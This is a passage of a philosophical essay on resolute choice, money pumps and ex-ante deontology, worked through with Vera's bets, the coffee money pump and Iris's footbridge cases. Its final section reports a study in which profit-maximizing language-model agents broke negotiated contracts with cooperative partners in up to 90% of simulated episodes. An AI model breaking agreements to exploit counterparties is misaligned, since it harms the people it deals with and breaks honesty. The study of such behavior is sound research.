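The ticket has a 1/3 chance of winning the $100 whatever the mix of black and yellow, because the coin is equally likely to pick either color. It is worth $34.33 to her. Waiting and then betting on the color the coin picks wins in the same cases and pays $1 more, so this is her best plan. But if the coin lands heads, following the plan would mean betting on black, which is worth only $27 to her, while a bet on red is worth $33.33. She would bet on red instead, and she would do the same after tails. Because she foresees this, she compares $33.33 with $34.33 and takes the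 ticket. However the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn, she gets $1 less than her best plan would have paid.

A resolute Vera waits, bets on the coin's color and gets the extra dollar. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen explains why she might go through with a bet she no longer likes. He thinks a person's present and future selves can cooperate. Jaffray adds that sophisticated choice is the solution game theory gives for players who don't cooperate, so it treats Vera's later self as another player whose moves she can only predict. But her selves have interests in common and can't hide their intentions from each other, which should make cooperation easier. Jaffray considers whether people can actually do this a fundamental problem for the theory.

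Mark Machina defends similar conduct for agents who violate Independence. Such an agent values a lottery as a whole, so outcomes that could have happened but didn't may still affect how she should choose after she learns which branch she is on.

Both defenses give up Decision-Tree Separability. Jaffray shows this with a variant of Vera's case. Suppose the coin's color is now black after tails as well as heads, and the ticket pays nothing. Her best plan is then probably to bet on red whichever way the coin lands, so a resolute Vera bets on red after heads. In the original version she bets on black after heads. The urn, the coin and the two bets in front of her are the same in both versions, which differ only in the ticket she turned down and in what she would have been offered if the coin had landed tails.

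Rabinowicz grants that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action and not to a whole course of action. He also thinks resoluteness helps only some agents with cyclic preferences. An agent whose cycle is benign can still say which options are worth choosing from the whole set, so she can pick a plan and follow it, but an agent whose cycle is vicious has no good plan to follow.

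### Honoring a plan or honoring what was best

There are two things a resolute agent might be faithful to, and Kowalczyk separates them using Case Two, where it is best for everyone at 12:00 that Iris wait an hour and then drop the suitcase. Following McClennen, she could say at 13:00 that refusing to push would mean going back on her plan. Following Machina, she could say that refusing would make everyone's prospects worse, judged by what people knew at 12:00. The two reasons come apart if she didn't make the right plan:

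| What Iris did at 12:00 | If she honors her plan | If she honors what was best |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to wait and push | Pushes | Pushes |
| Waited without a plan | Refuses | Pushes |
| Planned never to push | Refuses | Pushes |

Kowalczyk focuses on the second reason because it depends less on Iris's own state of mind. A, who is about to fall off the footbridge, has little reason to care what Iris resolved to do an hour ago. He may care more that her course of action was in his own interest at the time.

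The distinction also matters for Huemer's version of the torture case, in which Mary turns the first dial, quits, and meets the same prisoners ten years later. She had no plan, so she has none to follow. But if she could have turned both dials ten years ago, doing so would have been better for both men, and on the second reading she should still turn the second dial.

### What adopting a plan changes

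Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone spells out how it works. He finds six versions in the literature, and each begins with the agent adopting a plan, so his objections mainly target the first kind of faithfulness.

His test case is the Upfront Money Pump. The drinker plans to refuse all three offers and keep A, her one-lump cup. At the last offer she can have C, which she prefers to A, so the question is what adopting the plan has changed by then.

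#### Choosing against one's preference

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, she still prefers C, but she refuses it and keeps A without paying.

Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan is irrational at the moment of choice. The descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. If she prefers C after taking all of it into account, nothing is left to count in favor of A.

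Gauthier has suggested a reason for her to go ahead. When she made the plan, following it to the end was better than not adopting it, since without it she would have paid for A−. Gustafsson answers, with Bratman, that this was a good reason at offer 1 but isn't one at offer 3. By then A− is no longer available, and she gives up C by following the plan.

A defender can reply that Gustafsson judges the last step on its own, which resolute choice tells us not to do. If the drinker always judged her last step that way, she would never have reached it with her money. That is a benefit of resolute choice, but it gives her no reason to take C at offer 3, because by then she has the benefit whether or not she takes C. To accept the reply, one must already think that the merits of a whole plan can justify a step that has nothing else in its favor.

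#### Changing one's preferences

On the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she ranks A above A−, B and C. She turns down C because she no longer wants it.

Gustafsson's main objection is that this defense concedes the point. If an agent has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, they were defective, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He takes the same view of experiments in which people refuse to be pumped again and again, since they seem to have learned that their preferences were defective.

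He also objects that changing one's preferences is an act, so the decision tree should include it. The drinker then gains a third response to the opening offer, besides simply accepting or refusing it. An exploiter can charge her for changing her preferences. If the charge is high enough, she will prefer the other endings and pay for A− as before.

One reply is that people often form a preference only when they have to choose. Someone may have no preference between two careers until she faces the decision, and forming one then doesn't show that anything was wrong with her before. Gustafsson answers that lacking a preference because one hasn't compared the options is different from having a preferential gap. A gap exists only if she would still rank neither option as high as the other after comparing them. The reply wouldn't help the drinker, because she has compared the cups.

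The main objection doesn't matter to an agent who only wants to keep her money, because changing her preferences protects her whatever the change implies about the old ones. But she would have to give something up to change them, and she may not be able to change them at will.

The Constraint Approach, which is unrelated to deontic constraints, makes the plan even more binding, because the drinker can't depart from it once she adopts it. Gustafsson finds this hard to reconcile with experience, since people still seem able to break their plans. If she does have a way to bind herself, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast, that is again an extra option, like Iris's lock on the lever, and an exploiter can make it expensive.

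#### Caring about the plan itself

On the Fine-Grained Approach, the drinker cares whether she sticks to her plan, so the description of each outcome has to include whether she did. At offer 3 she prefers keeping A and sticking to the plan to taking C and breaking it.

Gustafsson asks why the agent would care about sticking to her plan. Whatever reasons she had for adopting it no longer apply, and having adopted it isn't itself a reason. If we describe A and C without mentioning the plan, she preferred C to A even when she made it.

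She might instead care about not being money-pumped. This looks more promising, because she can act on it at the first offer, before any cost is sunk, by refusing to pay for a cup she already has. Gustafsson replies with backward induction. After that refusal nobody can pump her anymore, so her dislike of being pumped gives her no reason to refuse the later offers, and she will take B. She knows from the start that she will lose A whatever she does, so that loss is in effect already sunk at offer 1. Paying at that point gets her A− instead of B, and she prefers A−.

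A related version gives the agent a second-order preference for steadfastness, a preference about which preferences guide her. Gustafsson thinks any such attitude belongs among her overall preferences, which brings us back to the Fine-Grained Approach.

The best reply is that people rationally care about how they arrived at an outcome. Gustafsson accepts this for Machina's mother, who cares whether her child got the treat fairly. He therefore can't reject every preference about the past and has to say which ones are reasonable. He is persuasive about coffee, because the drinker's earlier resolution makes no difference to the two remaining cups. Preferences about promises, consent and fair shares are harder to dismiss, and constraints often concern these things.

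#### Keeping a plan when nothing favors leaving it

The Conservative Approach requires less than any of these. An agent follows her plan unless she prefers to leave it. This won't help the drinker, who does prefer to leave hers, but it would help an agent with preferential gaps. Suppose Abraham set out intending to obey God. At the foot of the mountain he has no preference between going on and turning back, so he goes on, and he avoids damaging his son's trust for nothing.

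Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan in such a case. Abraham never planned to set out and then turn back, because staying home was better than that. At the foot of the mountain he can no longer stay home, so he no longer has that reason not to turn back. Gustafsson objects only to making the Conservative Approach a requirement. An agent may still adopt it as a policy, which doesn't violate separability.

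### Iris waits and then pushes

Resolute ex-ante deontology lifts the constraint if a course of action is, or earlier was, best for everyone. In Case One, Iris starts pushing and keeps pushing after she sees who is on the footbridge. In Case Two, she waits and pushes at 13:00. Each person gets the 2/3 chance of survival that foresight alone couldn't secure without harm, and nobody suffers a needless trauma. Iris also has no reason to avoid information, because learning who is on the footbridge won't change what she does.

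Judith Thomson once held such a view. According to Kowalczyk, her book *The Realm of Rights* (1990) treated the case as an exception to a general prohibition on killing. One may kill a person to save others if they all belonged to a group whose members stood to gain from the killing of whichever member turned out to be the victim, and if the only change since is that people now know who the victim is. The exception doesn't cover Transparent Footbridge, because pushing was never in everyone's interest. Thomson seems to have changed her mind by 2008.

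Suppose that A, on the footbridge at 13:00, asks Iris why she may kill him. She can truthfully say that the plan gave him a better chance than any other course, and even that she would have dropped him at noon if she hadn't been resolute. But A can reply that he will now live if she does nothing. Gauthier's reason for keeping a plan has the same weakness here as in the coffee case, where much less was at stake.

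Iris also can't appeal to Sequential Pareto at this point, since waiting and then refusing doesn't violate it. Her only reason to go on is the prospect everyone had at noon. Kowalczyk's objections all concern how strong a reason that earlier prospect can give her.

### Three objections from the past

Kowalczyk first objects that the view is sensitive to the distant past. Suppose that in 2020 Iris faces Transparent Footbridge and can see that A is on the bridge. In 1990 she foretold that she would face this situation with these three people. If she also foretold who would be in which suitcase, pushing was never in everyone's interest, so on this view she must not push. If she foretold everything except that detail, pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990, so she must push. Kowalczyk finds it hard to believe that A's life could depend on whether Iris foretold that detail.

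A follower of Thomson could reply that objective chance matters, not what anyone foresaw, so Iris's prophecy makes no difference. But the exception would then depend on whether it was ever a matter of chance who would end up on the footbridge. If chance plays much part in people's lives, there was probably a time when none of the three was more likely than not to be there, and pushing was in everyone's interest at that time. The exception would therefore cover almost every case and leave little of the constraint.

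The second objection is that the view doesn't say how much of the past counts. If all of it does, the agent has to search her whole history before she can act. Going back far enough also brings the view close to an old argument for impartiality, in which people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Kowalczyk notes that his argument is related, because in Opaque Footbridge nobody knows which position is theirs.

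The most natural limit is the moment when the agent first faced the choice, which in Case Two is 12:00. But suppose a stranger arrives at 13:00 with a second lever that does the same thing. He first faces the choice then, so he must not push, while Iris, standing next to him, must. Separability rules out this kind of difference between agents with the same options. Setting the limit at the moment the three people first came into danger avoids the problem, because that limit applies to the stranger too. Two groups of people in identical positions may then have different claims because of what happened an hour ago. That is easier to accept, since people's claims often depend on their history, but the start of a danger is rarely as clear as it is here, where someone shuffled three suitcases at a known time.

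Kowalczyk's third objection is that resolute choice undermines the intuitions that lead people to accept constraints. Most people are confident that it is wrong to throw a bystander in front of a trolley to save two others. On the resolute view they shouldn't be, because there may have been a time when throwing him was in everyone's interest. If the answer depends on whether there was such a time, confidence that people form without considering this can't be a reliable guide.

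A deontologist could answer that these judgments assume an ordinary history, in which the bystander happened to be walking by. This answer works only if she has a limit on how much of the past counts, because such a bystander could once have been any of the three. The second objection is therefore the central one. With a good limit, she could accept some sensitivity to the past and keep most of her intuitions.

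Kowalczyk thinks resolute versions of Hare's and Setiya's views have the same problems. The version of Hare's view he has in mind requires Iris to push if pushing was ever in everyone's interest. But a follower of Hare could use the Conservative Approach instead. If Iris planned at noon to wait and push, she can follow that plan at 13:00, when her reasons don't settle what to do. She then pushes, as everyone would have wanted at noon, without acting against her reasons. If she made no such plan, she can still follow Hare's policy of not intervening.

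This is the least demanding way of being resolute in the suitcase cases, but it has the same weakness as Hare's constraint, and A would die because of a tiebreaker.

### Do constrained agents already act against their preferences?

A deontologist may feel that Gustafsson's complaint about the Counter-Preferential Approach doesn't apply to her. Mac wishes for the world with one murder instead of two, but he still refuses to bring it about. If a person may rationally put a rule above her preferences, perhaps she may also put a plan above them.

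Much depends on what "preference" means. Gustafsson means what a person prefers after taking into account everything she cares about. If Mac cares about not murdering, he prefers to refuse, and his constraint never requires him to act against his preference. The complaint then applies to him as much as to the drinker.

But a constraint may instead be a limit on how Mac may pursue the things he cares about. In that case he does act against his preference, and the principle that this is always irrational implies that following his constraint is irrational, whether or not he has a plan. A deontologist who understands constraints this way has to reject the principle, so Gustafsson can't use it against her plans without begging the question. The deontologist still has to show that a plan is the same sort of limit. Mac can explain his constraint by pointing to the wrong he would do to Jack, but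 an agent who has merely decided on a plan wrongs nobody by changing it.

Her habit of putting rules first also helps her with only some plans. The ferry captain plans on Monday to stay ashore on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, her rule permits the trip and she wants the money, so to follow her plan she must give up something permitted, as she often must to respect a constraint. Iris would have to break a rule to follow her plan, because she planned to push at 13:00 and her original constraint forbids it. A deontologist should find that much worse than acting against a preference.

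Tomas has the same difficulty in the Timer Case. Kowalczyk points out that a resolute ex-post deontologist can avoid the needless trauma only by violating One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto at some point. If Tomas plans to stop the timer at 13:00, for example, he must let it run at 12:30, when stopping it would halve C's risk of death and affect nobody else. He can tell C that he is following a plan, but that plan was never better for C than the one he rejected.

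### Finding a plan and getting later selves to accept it

An agent who wants to be resolute must also find the right plan. Backward induction relies on separability, so she can't use it to find that plan. Comparing every plan directly soon becomes impractical. With ten coin flips, each followed by a yes-or-no choice, a plan has to settle what she would do at 2,046 possible choice points. Jaffray proposes computationally practical ways to find a resolute plan.

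All of them aim to avoid *dominated* plans. A plan is dominated if some other available plan is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. In the mildest version, *justifiable choice*, each later self promises only to avoid moves that aren't part of any undominated plan. The agent deletes those moves and uses backward induction on the rest. She will never fall for a money pump, because refusing to pay leaves her the same opportunities plus the fee. For the same reason, she won't pay to avoid information. But she can still end up following a dominated plan by combining moves from different undominated plans.

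Justifiable choice also doesn't guarantee a good plan. Vera's ticket is dominated, so she deletes it. She then waits and bets on red, which is worth $33.33 to her, although the ticket was worth $34.33. If we count a course as dominated when another is better for someone and worse for nobody, Iris's case is similar but much more serious. She deletes pushing at 12:00, waits, and then refuses to push at 13:00, which wastes nothing but halves everyone's chance of survival.

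For a stronger guarantee, Jaffray has the later selves cooperate without limit:

1. Assign several different sets of probabilities to the possible events.
2. For each set, use backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. This works because expected gains satisfy separability, and the resulting plan is undominated.
3. Go back through the tree from the end. At each point, choose by the agent's real standards, but only among continuations that belong to one of these plans.

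The agent ends up with an undominated plan that partly reflects what each of her selves wants. In this way, Vera finds the plan of betting on the coin's color, and Iris finds the plan of waiting and pushing.

Jaffray thinks it unrealistic that a later self would accept any sacrifice for the sake of the plan. In the limited version, each self accepts a continuation only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one she could enforce. After heads, Vera's plan requires her to give up a bet she values at $33.33 for one she values at $27, a loss of $6.33. She would follow the plan if she were willing to sacrifice up to $10, but not if her limit were $5. There may be no plan that all her selves accept, in which case their cooperation fails.

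It is unclear what the fixed amount would be for Iris. A deontologist whose constraint gives way when enough is at stake could say how many lives would justify pushing at 13:00, and perhaps accept a slightly smaller number for the sake of a good plan. If Iris's constraint has no such threshold, her later self won't make any concession to the plan, so she will still refuse to push under limited cooperation.

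### Treating the constraint as a plan

A deontologist could treat the constraint itself as a plan instead of letting a plan override it. She would have adopted this plan long ago and would now carry it out regardless of what looks best at the moment. This would explain why Mac doesn't reconsider whether to murder each time a murder would do some good.

But plans and constraints differ in who can cancel them. People may drop their own plans when they find a better one, and usually nobody can complain. If Mac's refusal to murder were such a plan, Jack's safety would depend on whether Mac had adopted it and hadn't since dropped it. Most deontologists believe that Mac must not murder Jack even if he never planned to refrain.

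The comparison also fails if the agent follows the plan that was best earlier instead of the one she adopted. Suppose A, B and C could choose a standing rule for Iris before knowing who would be on the footbridge. They would choose one that let her push, since that doubles each person's chance of survival. So a constraint against pushing could count as a standing plan only because she happened to adopt it.

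A final difficulty is that an agent can have more than one plan. If Iris has a standing plan never to kill and makes a new plan at noon to wait and push, resoluteness by itself doesn't settle which one she should keep.

A standing plan has a clearer justification when other people respond to it. Nora's refusal to lie sometimes costs her money, but buyers who know about it will trust what she says about her boat. In such cases, a reason to adopt the rule can also be a reason to be the kind of person who keeps it.

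### Keeping a contract after the other side has signed

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) apply this idea to contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They study AI agents built on language models that negotiate supply contracts and then carry them out. One of their theorems concerns a party who could profit from breaking a contract once the other party has accepted it.

Suppose a customer agrees to pay a caterer $100 in advance for food that costs $60 to make and is worth $130 to the customer.

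| Caterer's plan | If the customer signs: caterer | If the customer signs: customer | Does the customer sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | +$40 | +$30 | Yes |
| Deliver nothing | +$100 | −$100 | No |
| Skimp: food costing $50 and worth $110 | +$50 | +$10 | Yes |

The theorem assumes that both parties gain if both comply, that exploitation leaves the victim worse off than no deal, and that the customer knows the caterer's plan before signing. If the caterer plans to deliver nothing, the customer won't sign, and both get nothing. If he plans to deliver, she signs, and he makes $40. So he chooses the second of these plans and, because he is resolute, carries it out, although he could now make $60 more by keeping the food. A caterer who would reconsider after being paid would keep the money. A customer who knew this wouldn't sign, so he would earn nothing, even if he foresaw what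 he would do. Sajja and Zimmermann connect the result to Gauthier, who argued that it can be rational to constrain one's own pursuit of gain.

The third plan is the exception, because the customer still does better than with no deal if the caterer skimps, so she signs even though she knows he will. Skimping earns the caterer $50 instead of $40, so a resolute caterer plans to skimp and does. Resolute choice therefore rules out strong exploitation but not weak exploitation. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that people may still need institutions such as repeated dealings, reputation or penalties.

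They give a condition under which repetition is enough. Suppose the two sign such contracts indefinitely, and neither cooperates again after any breach. Then the caterer should comply if he values each future contract at no less than a certain fraction of the one before it. The fraction needed to deter him from delivering nothing is (100 − 40)/(100 − 0), or 60%. The fraction needed to deter him from skimping is (50 − 40)/(50 − 0), or 20%. So anyone patient enough not to cheat outright is also patient enough not to skimp, provided that the customer always notices. Their theorem assumes she does, but in practice a small breach is harder to spot than a large one.

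The customer could instead cheat by signing and then not paying. Sajja and Zimmermann show that a caterer who delivers regardless invites this, and that his best plan is to deliver only as long as she pays. This works less well if she withholds only the last payment, because he then has no more food to hold back. If he foresees this, he can refuse to sign, but he is still better off with the contract if the missing payment is small enough.

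In simulated contracts, language-model agents broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. When the researchers told them not to break agreements, or gave them institutional incentives, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the agents earned substantially less. The original prompts told each agent to maximize its own profit or utility, so these results don't show whether agents like these could be resolute if asked.

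The theorem justifies a rule against breaking contracts without assuming that breaking them is wrong. This rule is weaker than the constraint most people accept, which also forbids the caterer to skimp. It also protects only people who can refuse to deal. The customer can walk away from a caterer she doesn't trust, but Jack can't prevent his murder by refusing to deal, and A can't get out of his suitcase when he learns what Iris plans to do.
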